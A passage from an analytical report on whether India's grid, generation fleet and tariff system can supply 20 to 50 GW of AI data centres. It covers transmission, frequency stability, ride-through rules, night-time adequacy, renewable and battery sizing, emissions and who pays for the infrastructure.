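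The new link is a large addition for Maharashtra, since the draft plan's studies for 2026-27 had the state importing at most about 15 GW. But the link is for renewable power generally, and data centres will share it with every other customer. Supplying 50 GW of data centres entirely over such links would take more than eight of them, while the ten-year plan has 33.25 GW of HVDC for the whole country.

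The south may need new links even more. Chennai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Visakhapatnam are in the southern grid region. Grid India warned in its comments on the draft plan that the region's peak-season imports were already close to the limit. The CEA responded by adding more links from the west and east.

#### Moving the data centre to the power

It may be easier to build the data centres elsewhere. Officials are discussing whether to build them away from large cities and close to solar and wind farms, according to Energetica India's *India's AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026). In the draft plan's studies, Rajasthan exports about 44 GW at midday. A campus drawing 1 GW beside the solar farms would reduce that export, and the load on the transmission lines, by 1 GW.

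The saving is smaller after dark, when the campus would need batteries or power from elsewhere. But lines that are full of outgoing solar power at noon have spare capacity at night and could carry power back to the campus. This would make better use of the network than building separate lines to Mumbai or Chennai. Training AI models is the most suitable work for a remote site, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Banks and video services have stronger reasons to stay near the cities and the undersea cables.

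### What happens when the load changes suddenly

Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. India's grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and the large turbines across the country turn in step with it. When demand drops suddenly, the turbines receive more power than they deliver, so they speed up and the frequency rises. The inertia of their heavy rotating parts slows this change.

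When load is lost, the frequency initially changes at a rate equal to the lost load times 50 Hz, divided by twice the energy stored in the spinning machines. If 150 GW of turbines are running and each stores enough energy to supply its full output for four seconds, together they store 600 gigawatt-seconds.

| Load lost | Initial rise in frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.4 GW | 0.02 Hz per second |
| 1.5 GW | 0.06 Hz per second |
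| 10 GW | 0.42 Hz per second |

Other power stations can correct the first two within seconds, but the last could push the frequency out of its safe range before they respond. Inertia is lower at midday, when solar panels replace some of the turbines, so the same loss has a greater effect then.

#### Data centres that disconnect together

The best-known case happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A protective device failed on a 230 kV line and the voltage fluctuated briefly. About 60 data centres switched to their own backup power in response, which removed 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. Grid operators had to reduce power stations' output to prevent a blackout, according to Outlook Business.

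Each data centre responded as its designers intended, but all of them responded to the same dip. According to Pillai's presentation, the frequency rose from 60 to 61.2 Hz, which is almost certainly a mistake. The grid of eastern North America is larger than India's, and losing 1.5 GW of demand would raise its frequency by a few hundredths of a hertz. The more serious danger was local, because the voltage around a cluster rises when its load disappears and can then trip other equipment.

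No Indian city could produce an event of that size yet. Mumbai's data centres have 707 MW of IT capacity, so together they would draw about 0.9 GW at peak. Google's hub at Visakhapatnam could exceed that on its own in about 2031. Saxena warned in February of "silent exits" of 1 to 1.5 GW or more, and said the grid could not absorb all of the risk.

#### AI training and power swings

During training, thousands of chips work in sync on the same calculation. They compute at full power, pause to exchange results, and start again. The campus's demand may therefore jump up and down within a few seconds, although over a day it looks like a steady load, which is how Kumar describes data centres.

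Pillai gives the example of a training cluster whose demand falls from 500 MW to 100 MW within seconds or minutes. He says studies by the Texas grid operator and others found possible swings of up to 1 GW several times a minute. He also says present grids cannot handle changes of more than 20% in seconds. The presentation includes no measurements to support these numbers, and 20% cannot be a universal limit, because a strong substation can absorb a swing that would disrupt a weak one.

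A single 400 MW swing would hardly affect the frequency of the Indian grid, as the table shows. Repeated swings are more of a concern. Generators in distant regions naturally speed up and slow down relative to one another, in cycles that typically last a few seconds. A large load that pulsed at the same rhythm could strengthen these oscillations, because each pulse would add to them.

#### Batteries and power electronics

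The simplest remedy is to smooth the demand before it reaches the grid. In Pillai's example, a battery could hold the campus at a constant 300 MW by supplying 200 MW when the chips draw 500 MW and absorbing 200 MW when they draw 100 MW. The battery would have to respond quickly, but if each phase lasts ten seconds, it would need to store only 0.56 megawatt-hours.

A STATCOM (static synchronous compensator) uses power electronics to raise or lower the local voltage almost instantly. It stores no energy, so it needs batteries or supercapacitors to smooth power as well. Pillai describes a typical American unit of 115 MVA, with half its capacity for power swings. Four such units would cover the 200 MW in the example. According to Salge, Hitachi Energy is developing similar equipment with data centre companies and aims to smooth the swings close to the chips.

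Operators can also limit how fast a job's power use rises, or avoid starting several jobs at once. Pillai proposes that AI campuses notify the grid controller at least an hour before starting a large job. This would help controllers schedule power stations, but it would not reduce swings that last seconds.

### The rules India is writing

Grid operators need ride-through rules, which require large customers to stay connected through short disturbances, because a data centre with its own battery can still disconnect during a voltage dip.

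India's technical standards for grid connections date from 2007, and Pillai says current regulations do not suit single loads above 200 or 300 MW. The CEA published a draft replacement in July 2026 and invited comments until 2 September. According to Power Line's *Getting Future Ready* (2026), the draft would require customers of 50 MW or more that connect through power electronics, as most data centres do, to stay connected during specified changes in voltage and frequency. They would also need equipment to receive instructions from the grid's control centres. If a customer broke the rules, the CEA could order it disconnected until it complied.

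India's 50 MW threshold looks too high. The 60 data centres that dropped off the Virginia grid averaged 25 MW each, so a similar rule might have missed most of them. Mumbai's sites are even smaller. According to AEMC, Australia's energy market rule-maker, the threshold proposed there is 30 MW, which is also above the Virginia average. A rule for groups of data centres near the same substation, whatever the size of each, would address the risk better.

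Adopting the standard early would save money. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, Ireland is introducing new duties for large customers on its transmission network, but data centres there can apply for 24-month exemptions while they work towards compliance. India has built only about a tenth of the capacity in the forecast for 2030, so most of its data centres could meet the standard from the day they open. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites designed for Texas's ride-through standard are about to open. Cooper's company sells ride-through equipment, so it has an interest in strict rules.

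Power plants will face new requirements too. Most solar inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current, follow the grid's existing voltage and cannot hold it steady by themselves. Grid-forming inverters can create a stable voltage, which replaces some of the support that turbines provide. A separate draft from September, the Central Electricity Authority's *Technical Standards for Construction of Electric Plants and Electric Lines* (2026), would require at least 15% of the inverters at new renewable plants, and all inverters for batteries, to be grid-forming from July 2027.

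### What AI can add to grid management

The upgrades listed in the October forecast included AI to help run the system. AI can help make good use of the existing network and, in a few cases, postpone an addition, but it cannot replace the equipment that carries power. GE Vernova is upgrading grid software in India's northern and eastern regions, but Vera Silva, a senior executive at the company, told Chowdhary that AI "does not replace infrastructure investment".

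Software that tracks the weather can let a transmission line carry more power. A line's limit depends mainly on how hot the conductor gets, and operators usually set it for a hot, still day. With sensors and forecasts, they can safely allow more current when it is cool or windy. The gain is smallest on still, hot evenings, when India most needs the capacity.

The campus with three 500 MVA transformers is a more promising case. If one failed, the other two would fall short by 53 MVA, or 5% of the load. Pareek and Soonee say that trials abroad have cut AI workloads by 20 to 30% for short periods. If software could reliably cut the campus's draw by 5% within minutes, the campus might not need the fourth transformer. But replacing a failed transformer can take months, and the operator would have to accept slightly less computing throughout.

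AI needs data to predict demand, but forecasting models have had little data on AI training loads, and data centre operators rarely share real-time figures. Control-room software is also too slow to respond in the first fraction of a second after a fault, when automatic protection has to act by itself. Salge expects AI to help with planning scenarios and automated responses while human operators keep the final decision.

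### Is India better prepared than other countries?

Several people in the industry think so. Salge says India plans data centres, power stations and transmission together, and Schierenbeck, his chief executive, told CNA that the country strengthened its network before adding more renewable power. Both men work for a company that sells to Indian utilities and has reason to praise them. Kumar, who buys power equipment, similarly says India has begun to map data centre demand before most of it arrives, while other countries have had to adapt their networks under pressure. Mohit Bhargava of the University of California, Berkeley, says India builds transmission faster than the United States, as Abhijeet Kumar reports in *AI forcing a rethink on data centre needs*.

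Other countries show what happens when planning comes late. In Sydney, the grid company Transgrid (2026) says it cannot offer capacity to any new large data centre unless the network is expanded. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem (2026), says many projects in the queue for connections will probably never go ahead and are blocking others that are ready. Ireland temporarily stopped approving new data centres around Dublin.

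India's record on carrying out its plans is less impressive. PV Tech's *India’s CEA proposes mandatory storage for new solar, wind projects from 2027* reports that more than 43 GW of renewable projects have won auctions but stalled, and describes transmission as a key constraint. In April, Outlook Business' *Data Centre Boom Pushes India to Rethink Power Planning* reported that the CEA is also worried that the clustering of data centres in a few states could affect grid stability.

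For solar and wind power, the government identified promising zones, and the CEA planned lines to them before developers had committed to every plant. Data centres have no equivalent list. Abhishek Ranjan, who runs one of Delhi's distribution companies, asked the CEA in February to draw up a national plan of possible sites. He warned that without one, developers would choose locations first, utilities would add wires wherever they were needed, and customers would pay for the waste. A list published in early 2027 would leave just enough time to build lines to the chosen sites by the end of 2030.

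## Can enough electricity be generated at every hour?

India could probably generate enough electricity over a year for 50 GW of data centres, but supplying them at night is much harder. The country already runs short of power on some evenings, most of its new capacity is solar, and a data centre draws almost as much at 10 pm as at noon.

### Why half of India's capacity is not spare

India's installed capacity of 555 GW is about twice the record demand of 270.8 GW, but not all of it can run at every hour. The table shows an estimate of how much can run late on a summer evening. The estimate is based on the January 2026 capacities in Energetica India's *CEA unveils long term national resource adequacy plan*, which total 520.5 GW.

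| Source | Installed, GW | Available around 10:30 pm in late May, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 141 | 0 |
| Coal and nuclear | 237 | 182 |
| Wind | 55 | 13 |
| Large hydro | 51 | 40 |
| Gas and diesel | 21 | 10 |
| Biomass, small hydro and other | 17 | 8 |
| Total (rounded) | 521 | 253 |

The coal and nuclear figure excludes the 40.6 GW that was out of service on 24 May 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Power Demand Tracker* (2026), and the roughly 7% of output that these plants use themselves. The other figures are assumptions: wind at its yearly average, dams at about 80% and gas plants at half power for lack of fuel. Demand on 24 May peaked at 247.9 GW at 10:36 pm, and India fell 0.45 GW short during the night, so the figure of 253 GW must be close. Most of the capacity that developers have added since January is solar, which generates nothing at that hour.

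Meeting demand at night is difficult because people now leave their air conditioners running. On 25 April, demand reached 256 GW in mid-afternoon, dipped at around 6 pm and returned to afternoon levels between 9:30 pm and midnight, according to Down To Earth's *Decoding India's record 256 GW power peak* (2026). The previous night, supply had fallen short of demand by as much as 5.4 GW. Wholesale prices that month swung from about ₹1.5 per kilowatt-hour by day to ₹10, the regulator's ceiling, after dark (Financial Express' *Sunny days, strained nights*).

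September was worse, although it is normally an easier month. Night-time shortages reached 7.7 GW after a weak monsoon cut hydropower, and about 40% of the coal plants in a government survey held less than a quarter of the coal they should have had (Mehta, *India’s Power Shortage Surpasses Summer Levels As Weak Monsoon Hits Hydropower*).

India wastes some of its solar power at midday. Grid operators told solar farms to hold back nearly 11 TWh in 15 months, according to AsiaOne's *India's power demand is surging* (2026), partly because transmission lines were full and partly because coal plants cannot reduce their output far or fast enough. That is 8.8 TWh a year, about as much as all of India's data centres use, according to official estimates. But the data centres could have used this power only to replace what they were drawing from other sources at midday, and they would still have needed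 another supply at night.

At a load factor of 70%, the 20 GW of data centres forecast for 2030 would add an average of 14 GW to demand all night, nearly twice September's worst shortage. The 50 GW forecast for 2035 would add 35 GW.

### What India plans to build

The CEA's March 2026 generation plan would more than double India's capacity in ten years. The 2036 figures come from Business Standard's *India's power capacity may double by 2036, led by non-fossil sources*.

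| Source | January 2026, GW | March 2036, GW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 141 | 509 |
| Wind | 55 | 155 |
| Large hydro | 51 | 78 |
| Nuclear | 9 | 22 |
| Biomass, small hydro and other | 17 | 22 |
| Coal | 228 | 315 |
| Gas and diesel | 21 | 20 |
| Total (rounded) | 521 | 1,121 |

Storage is additional to this total, because batteries and pumped storage (which pumps water uphill and lets it flow back through turbines) only return electricity that something else has generated.

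The CEA's chairperson, Prasad, said in October that renewable capacity had reached 308 GW and would reach around 500 GW by 2030 and 800 GW by 2035-36, The Tribune reported. All three figures include large dams, and probably nuclear power too. The 500 GW target officially covers everything except fossil fuels, and the 800 GW is close to the plan's 786 GW of non-fossil capacity for 2036, which includes 22 GW of nuclear. The 308 GW is also consistent with non-fossil capacity, which was 272 GW in January and has been growing by roughly 50 GW a year. S&P Global gives only 223 GW of renewables for March 2026, apparently because it leaves out large dams.

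The difference between capacity and output matters more than these definitions. The CEA expects solar to provide 27% of India's electricity in FY2036 and wind 9%, according to Power Peak Digest's *India formalises long-term resource adequacy framework for power sector*. ETV Bharat's *India Plans To Double Power Capacity To 1121 GW By 2035-36* (2026) reports that total generation that year would be 3,450 TWh. Solar farms would thus average about 21% of their maximum output over the year, a figure known as the capacity factor, compared with about 23% for wind farms and 61% for coal plants. Because of its higher capacity factor, coal would still generate 49% of the electricity with only 28% of the capacity.

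#### Is green power growing fast enough?

Prasad was confident about capacity and storage. "Storage is not an issue," he said, because it was picking up and would come very soon. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, had warned at the same CEA conclave a day earlier that power generation, "especially green power", was not growing fast enough to meet future computing needs, according to The Tribune.

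The arithmetic supports Prasada's warning, even though India adds 50 GW of renewables a year. At the capacity factors above, that much new solar and wind produces about 95 TWh a year, while the CEA expects annual demand to grow by an average of 152 TWh a year between FY2025 and FY2036. Other sources must therefore supply more than a third of the growth, and coal will supply most of that. Even if India carries out the whole plan, its coal plants will generate about 40% more electricity in FY2036 than they do now.

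Prasad's confidence about storage is harder to justify. The plan calls for 174 GW of storage by March 2036, able to hold 888 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Das reports in *Transition 2.0* that by July 2026 India had commissioned 7.5 GWh and had another 140 GWh under construction, awarded or out to tender. The commissioned storage would run 35 GW of data centres for 13 minutes, though the 7.5 GWh figure probably covers only batteries, since India also has about 7 GW of pumped storage in operation.

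Batteries can be installed quickly, and their prices have fallen steeply. But India imports 75 to 80% of its battery cells, and most of the world's supply comes from one country. Batteries that last only a few hours are also of limited use on a long night. When the CEA plans for the evening peak, it counts a six-hour battery at its full power but a four-hour battery at only 67%. The 80 GW of batteries in the plan would last about four hours, so they would count as roughly 54 GW.

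#### The margin after dark

Planners judge whether supply is secure by the reserve margin, the reliable capacity left over at peak demand as a percentage of that peak. In its main scenario, the CEA expects the margin after dark to be negative from 2026-27 to 2028-29. It recommends postponing maintenance due in the peak season, bringing nearly finished plants into service sooner and building storage faster.

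In the CEA's alternative case, in which demand runs a year behind forecast, the margin stays positive. Demand has followed that path so far. May's record demand was close to the 270 GW that the CEA had forecast for last year and well below the 289 GW it had thought possible this year. Yet India still had shortages because plants broke down, rivers ran low and coal ran short, so a positive margin is only modest reassurance.

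The CEA expects a margin of 13 to 14% after dark by FY2036. The plan probably allows for about 15 GW of data centres by then, so reaching 50 GW would add another 35 GW of demand at their highest draw, or about 25 GW on average. If the evening peak is close to the 459 GW national peak, the margin would shrink to 5 to 8%. There is little room for that, because even without the extra data centres, the risk of a shortfall exceeded the CEA's limit in 23 of its 100 simulations of that year.

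Planners have nine years to add more capacity for 2035 but only four before 2030, when the October forecast puts data-centre demand at nearly 20 GW.

### How many solar and wind farms does a data centre need?

CleanMax's rule is that a 1 GW AI data centre needs 3 GW of solar, 3 GW of wind and 3 GWh of storage to run on 75% renewable power. Usmani reported that Jain, the company's founder, put the total cost at ₹400 billion. The article converts this to $4.8 billion, but the exchange rate it uses for CleanMax's own spending gives $4.2 billion.

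Under the rule, supplying 50 GW would take 300 GW of solar and wind and 150 GWh of storage, which would cost ₹20 trillion (about $210 billion). If 50 GW is the peak demand and the average is 35 GW, 210 GW of solar and wind might be enough, and the total cost might be ₹14 trillion.

Jain's figure of ₹400 billion is consistent with other costs. CleanMax spends up to ₹90 billion a year to build about 1.5 GW, so 6 GW would cost ₹360 billion. The CEA assumes that batteries cost ₹50 million per megawatt. If each battery lasts four hours, that is about ₹12.5 billion per GWh, so 3 GWh would add ₹38 billion, for a total of about ₹398 billion.

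A data centre drawing a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year, and 75% of that is 6.6 TWh. At the capacity factors implied by the CEA's plan, 3 GW of solar would produce 5.5 TWh a year and 3 GW of wind 6.0 TWh. The total of 11.5 TWh is 75% more than the renewable share requires and nearly a third more than the data centre's entire consumption. To match the annual total alone, about 3.4 GW of plant in the same mix would be enough to supply the 6.6 TWh.

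#### Matching supply hour by hour

Much of that energy arrives when the data centre cannot use it. At noon in clear weather, 3 GW of solar panels may produce more than twice what the site needs, but they produce nothing at night.

The table shows a test of the rule on a simple model of a site drawing 1 GW, or 24 GWh a day. The model assumes that solar meets all the site's demand for ten hours a day and that the battery fills every day. It also assumes that wind farms average 45% of their maximum output in four windy monsoon months and 12% in the other eight, or 23% over the year.

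| GWh per day | Windy months | Other months |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of daylight | 10 | 10 |
| Wind during the other 14 hours | 14 | 5 |
| Battery | Not needed | 3 |
| Total supplied, out of 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Share of demand | 100% | 75% |

The annual average is 83%. Cloudy monsoon days, windless nights and battery losses would lower it, so Jain's 75% is believable. Most of the apparent excess is due to hourly matching.

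Jain's commercial interest may have influenced the choice of equipment, since a company that earns its money from solar and wind farms has more reason to recommend another gigawatt of wind than a larger battery. In the model's calmer months, almost 6 GWh of daytime power goes unused each day because the battery is already full. Doubling the battery to 6 GWh would raise the renewable share in those months from 75 to 88% and add less than a tenth to the cost.

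A University of California, Berkeley, study examined a 1 GW auction held by the Solar Energy Corporation of India for round-the-clock renewable power, and found a design that uses no wind power. Winning bidders must supply at least 90% of the contracted power in six peak hours that the buyer chooses, 70% in the other hours without sun and 50 to 60% while the sun is up. They pay a penalty of 1.5 times the price for any shortfall, measured every 15 minutes.

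IANS's *Renewables backed by batteries can beat new coal on cost in India* reports that, based on ten years of hourly weather data, the cheapest way to meet these terms at a good site such as Rajasthan was 3 GW of solar with 12 GWh of batteries. With eight useful hours of sun a day, the terms guarantee about 70% of a steady 1 GW. At the unit costs above, the plant would cost around ₹330 billion, which is less than CleanMax's design, but it would supply a slightly smaller share of the data centre's power. The data centre would buy most of the remaining power at midday, when it is cheapest.

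Seven developers won contracts at ₹5.25 to ₹5.26 per kilowatt-hour, fixed for 25 years. Such close bids suggest the price is realistic, but the developers have yet to build the plants and run them through a bad monsoon.

The think tank Ember estimated that solar could meet 90% of India's total demand with 4.9 GW of panels and 13.5 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of average demand, according to Down To Earth's *Batteries are now cheap enough*. A data centre would probably need somewhat more storage, because its demand falls less at night than the country's.

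| Design | Renewable share | Plant for 50 GW of data centres | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanMax | 75% | 150 GW solar, 150 GW wind | 150 GWh |
| Berkeley | About 70% | 150 GW solar | 600 GWh |
| Ember, for an average draw of 35 GW | 90% | 172 GW solar | 473 GWh |

The wind capacity in CleanMax's design is the least realistic requirement. India expects to have 155 GW of wind farms by March 2036, and it added 14.8 GW between April 2023 and June 2026, according to *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead*. At that pace, building 150 GW would take more than 30 years. The solar designs need half to two-thirds as much storage as the CEA plans for the whole country, but factories can increase battery output faster than developers can find windy land.

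S&P Global is much less concerned about the amount of renewable capacity. It estimated that data centres would require another 15 to 30 GW by 2030, about a tenth of planned additions, Das Gupta reported in *India's data centres may become 2nd-biggest power buyer in Apac region*. S&P expects data centres to use 44 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, and about 23 GW of solar and wind would produce that much in a year. The estimate therefore seems to match supply and demand over a whole year, so other generators would have to meet demand at night.

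### What "renewable" means in a power contract

A data centre can run on coal power every night and still claim to use only renewable power, as long as its owner pays for enough solar or wind power over the year.

In the simplest contract, a solar or wind farm delivers electricity to the data centre through the grid, and the two sides account for it as it arrives. The data centre gets the rest of its power from other sources. Jain says the largest technology companies increasingly prefer a more flexible contract that lets them buy only a project's environmental attributes, meaning the right to count its clean output as their own, while the electricity goes to other customers.

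The buyer can also guarantee the solar farm a price. Suppose it promises ₹4 per kilowatt-hour and the farm sells its power on the exchange at midday for ₹1.5. The buyer pays the ₹2.5 difference and claims the clean electricity as its own. After sunset, the buyer's data centre, which may be in another state, uses whatever electricity the local grid supplies. Jain says the seller earns the same either way.

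These contracts can still reduce emissions, wherever the data centre is. They do so if the guaranteed price persuades a bank to finance a solar farm that would not otherwise be built, and the farm's output replaces coal. The reduction is smaller if the farm adds to a midday surplus that the grid already cannot absorb. The contracts do not supply the data centre's demand at night, so they are not a substitute for firm capacity.

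Many operators have promised to use 100% renewable power, including Amazon's cloud business by 2030 and the Indian company Sify by 2027. Almost any of them could buy enough renewable energy to match their annual consumption, but matching it hour by hour would require much more storage than Indian developers have built so far. In July the government told Parliament that renewables would primarily serve the 26.3 GW of new data centre load, but did not specify whether the matching would be annual or hourly.

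### How much carbon dioxide would 50 GW cause?

At 307 TWh a year, the answer depends mostly on what generates the power at night. Two mixes give very different totals.

In the first case, data centres use the average mix of India's grid. Each megawatt-hour from the grid produced 0.727 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023-24, according to Saur Energy's *CEA report redefines CO2 baseline for Indian power sector*. At that rate, 50 GW would produce about 223 million tonnes a year, roughly 18% of what India's power stations emit now.

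In the second, solar and wind physically supply 75% of the power and coal supplies the rest. Coal plants emit about one tonne per megawatt-hour, so the total is about 77 million tonnes. Making the panels, turbines and batteries would add a little to this.

If the CEA's plan succeeds, coal's share of generation will fall, so the first mix has too much coal for 2035. With coal at 49%, the grid would emit an average of about 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, which puts the data centres' emissions at roughly 150 million tonnes. But an average can understate the emissions that new demand causes. If India runs coal plants harder each night to supply data centres, each extra megawatt-hour from those plants adds about a tonne.

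### Coal, nuclear and gas

#### Coal

Coal is the government's main answer to the evening shortage. On 13 October, two days before playing down the effect of data centres, Prasad said that rising demand might require much more coal capacity than planned. News reports differ on what his range of 105 to 150 GW meant. IANS's *India's rapid power demand sparks need for additional coal generation* (2026) reported that India might need this much on top of current expansion plans. Free Press Journal's *India May Need Up To 150 GW Additional Coal Power Capacity* presented the range as if it replaced an earlier target of 97 GW.

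The second reading is almost certainly right. The earlier target would have brought coal capacity to 307 GW, which implies a starting point of 210 GW. Adding 105 GW to that gives 315 GW, the figure in the March plan. Adding 150 GW gives 360 GW, so the upper end of Prasad's range is 45 GW above the plan.

If coal alone supplied the unplanned data centres, India would have to build about 45 GW of coal plants to deliver the extra 35 GW they would draw at their peak. This allows for the share of plants out of service on 24 May and the power that coal plants use themselves. The match with Prasad's 45 GW is a coincidence. He was speaking about demand in general, so that capacity may well be needed for air conditioners.

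Coal suits a steady load, and India mines most of the coal it uses. A coal plant normally cannot run below 55% of its capacity, which is one reason solar farms have to switch off at noon. Data centres ease this problem slightly, because they use power at noon too. The larger risk is financial, because a plant that opens in 2033 has to earn money for decades, and batteries and solar are already cheaper than new coal, according to Berkeley research.

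Construction would also have to speed up. India added 21 GW of coal capacity between April 2023 and June 2026, about 6.5 GW a year. Reaching 315 GW by March 2036 would require adding about 8.5 GW a year, and reaching 360 GW would require about 13 GW a year. About 41 GW was under construction when the CEA published its plan.

#### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants produce the low-carbon, round-the-clock power that data centres need, but India can build few of them by 2035. It has 8.8 GW of nuclear capacity now, 6.6 GW under construction and another 7 GW in planning or awaiting approval. If all the new reactors opened by March 2036, they would supply about 11 or 12 GW on average, a third of what 50 GW of data centres would draw, and other customers would also want some of that power.

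The government also wants at least five Indian-designed small modular reactors running by 2033, according to Power Line. Small reactors usually produce no more than 300 MW each, so five would add at most 1.5 GW. The official target of 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047 could matter a great deal for data centres built in the 2040s.

#### Gas

Gas plants can start quickly in the evening and emit about half as much carbon dioxide as coal plants. American developers often choose gas for these reasons, but India has little gas of its own, and the CEA plans no major additions to the country's 20 GW of gas capacity.

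India could import more liquefied natural gas (LNG). Its terminals can receive 50 to 55 million tonnes a year but run at only 35 to 40% of that capacity, according to The Core's *AI Hyperscalers Will Change India’s Power Demand And Renewables Aren’t Enough* (2026). That leaves room for about 30 to 36 million tonnes more, but generating 307 TWh would take 41 million tonnes, since an efficient plant gets about 7.5 MWh of electricity from a tonne. LNG is also expensive, and its supply is insecure. In 2026 the war with Iran cut supplies from Qatar, India's largest supplier, and some Indian gas plants ran below capacity in April for lack of fuel.

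Turbines are also scarce. *Energy solutions will be crucial for data centres* (Das, 2026) reports that Krishna Jonnalagadda, GE Vernova's chief technology officer, said in August that the company was taking orders for 2031. That is too late for the 2030 forecast but in time for the 2035 one.

Atanu Mukherjee, who heads the energy technology company Dastur Energy, proposes turning Indian coal into gas, which would avoid gas imports. He told The Core that renewables would complement fossil fuels but not largely replace them. Turning coal into gas loses some of its energy and releases carbon dioxide, so the gas would be less clean than natural gas unless the plants captured that carbon. Batteries now look better for short evening peaks, but gas could be more useful during a week of cloudy, still weather, when there is little solar or wind power to recharge batteries.

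### Moving the computing to sunnier hours

Data centres could also use less power when the grid is short of it. A company can pause training an AI model for a few hours, or send some work to another country where power is plentiful. But it has to answer users, process payments and stream video without delay.

Data centres could cut demand by about 6 GW, not far below September's worst shortage, if AI accounts for two-thirds of their 35 GW average draw in 2035 and operators reduce AI's power use by 25%. That reduction is the middle of the range that Pareek and Soonee report from trials abroad. *An analysis of methodology, projections, and the critical gaps*, a critique of the CEA's plan, argues that the plan may overstate how many power stations India needs because it leaves out this kind of flexibility. Pankaj Agarwal, the power secretary, has called for prices that vary by time of day and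 for schemes that pay customers to cut demand, according to Construction World.

High prices alone will probably not persuade AI companies to pause their chips. The equipment in a 1 GW AI data centre costs roughly $48 billion, based on the earlier estimate, or about $1.1 million an hour when spread over five years. An hour's electricity costs only about $105,000 at the exchange's ceiling price of ₹10 per kilowatt-hour, so an operator that paused its chips would lose about ten times what it saved.

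Buying batteries is cheaper than pausing AI equipment if shortages come on more than about ten evenings a year. Covering 6 GW for three hours takes 18 GWh of batteries, which would cost about $2.4 billion, or $200 million a year over twelve years. Pausing 6 GW of AI equipment for the same three hours would waste about $20 million of its value. Pausing makes more sense for rare emergencies, and for chips that would have been idle anyway.

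## Who would pay?

Data centres normally pay for the equipment that serves only them. Other customers share the cost of the wider network, and may also have to pay for lines and power stations that data centres ask for and then don't use. Taxpayers contribute through state concessions. Andhra Pradesh has offered one project concessions worth up to ₹191 billion, or about $2 billion.

### How an electricity bill works

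A business customer's electricity bill has two main parts, as The Indian Express' *How Andhra plans to power AI ambitions* explains. The customer pays a fixed charge regardless of how much electricity it uses, which goes towards keeping power stations available, building transmission lines, paying staff and maintaining the network. It also pays an energy charge that depends on consumption. In practice, Indian utilities also recover some of their fixed costs through the energy charge, so when a customer uses less than planned, other customers have to cover part of those costs.

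Businesses pay more than it costs to serve them so that farmers and households can pay less, an arrangement called cross-subsidy. Businesses account for about 45% of electricity demand, according to Sharma (2026), in *Will AP govt's power distribution licence to Google Data Center impact legacy*, so utilities depend heavily on them. State budgets also help keep tariffs low. In July, Andhra Pradesh approved an advance subsidy of ₹13.8 billion to its three distribution companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Government Sanctions Rs 1,381 Crore Advance Tariff Subsidy To DISCOMs* (2026).

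A customer that buys power directly from a generator, under open access, no longer pays the utility's full tariff. Instead it owes a cross-subsidy surcharge, which replaces the subsidy it paid towards other customers' bills, and an additional surcharge for power the utility had already contracted to buy. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Indian Railways must pay both. It warned that utilities could otherwise be left with "underutilised infrastructure and power purchase commitments", according to Business Standard's *Railways a consumer under Electricity Act, liable for surcharges*.

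### When other customers gain or lose

A new data centre lowers other customers' bills if it pays the utility more than the costs it adds. The utility serving Visakhapatnam has a peak load of about 4 GW, according to Financial Express' *Google as licensee ill-conceived*. At a load factor of 70%, it would sell about 24.5 TWh a year. If its fixed costs were ₹3 per kilowatt-hour sold, they would total ₹74 billion a year. A 1 GW campus with the same load factor would add 6.1 TWh of annual sales. If the campus added no fixed costs, the average fixed cost would fall to ₹2.40 per kilowatt-hour, saving every customer ₹0.60 per kilowatt-hour.

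That best case is unlikely for a campus this large, because the utility would need more generating capacity and probably more lines. If the new fixed costs exceed ₹3 for each kilowatt-hour the campus buys, other customers' bills go up.

Evening power is the most likely reason for an increase. If the utility charges the campus ₹7 per kilowatt-hour and has to buy at the exchange's ceiling price of ₹10, it loses ₹3 per kilowatt-hour, or ₹12 million a night if it supplies 1 GW for four hours. If the campus buys its own power, the utility avoids this loss, but the campus still competes with utilities for the same scarce supply and can push up the price they pay.

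Exemptions from network charges also move costs to other customers, because line owners still have to recover their money. In August the central electricity regulator, CERC, proposed waiving inter-state transmission charges for up to 25 years for certain batteries built with renewable plants, according to Indian Infrastructure's *CERC issues draft CERC (Sharing of Inter-State Transmission Charges and Losses)* (2026). That would make round-the-clock renewable power cheaper for data centres. Other customers would cover the waived charges, though lower evening prices might offset part of this cost.

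### A 1 GW connection for a 400 MW campus

Suppose a transmission company spends ₹10 billion on a substation and line for a 1 GW campus. Interest, depreciation, profit and maintenance come to 15% of that, or ₹1.5 billion, each year for 25 years. Customers pay in proportion to the capacity they book, so if the campus never draws more than 400 MW, the unused 600 MW costs ₹0.9 billion a year.

| Arrangement | The campus pays | Other customers pay |
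|---|---|---|
| Developer funds the works | The full cost | Nothing |
| Shared works, booking stays at 1 GW | ₹1.5 billion a year | Nothing |
| Shared works, booking cut to 400 MW | ₹0.6 billion a year, plus a single payment of ₹1.35 billion | ₹0.9 billion a year, less the single payment |

A customer usually pays for equipment that serves only that customer. For example, Andhra Pradesh's order for Reliance requires the company to pay for the grid infrastructure at its site.

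The last row is the risky one. Under CERC's *Connectivity and General Network Access to the Inter-State Transmission System* (2024), if a customer on a state's grid gives up access to the inter-state network, it pays up to 18 months of charges on the capacity it surrenders. The example applies this rule to all the works. Over 25 years the unused capacity would cost ₹22.5 billion, and the exit payment would cover only 6% of that.

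If the customers of Visakhapatnam's utility had to cover ₹0.9 billion a year by themselves, they would pay about ₹0.04 more per kilowatt-hour. The increase would be smaller if customers across the state or the country shared the cost. Customers could therefore afford one campus that uses less power than expected, and another customer may take over the spare capacity.

A general slump would be harder to absorb, because many campuses would give up capacity at once and nobody would want it. Andhra Pradesh is particularly exposed. Its transmission company is planning a network around Visakhapatnam that could carry more than 15 GW of data centre load by 2034, according to *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026). The state's top energy official calls this "Infrastructure First" and says it means adding transmission before demand has fully appeared.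 The company itself expects demand to reach nearly 15 GW only in FY2037.

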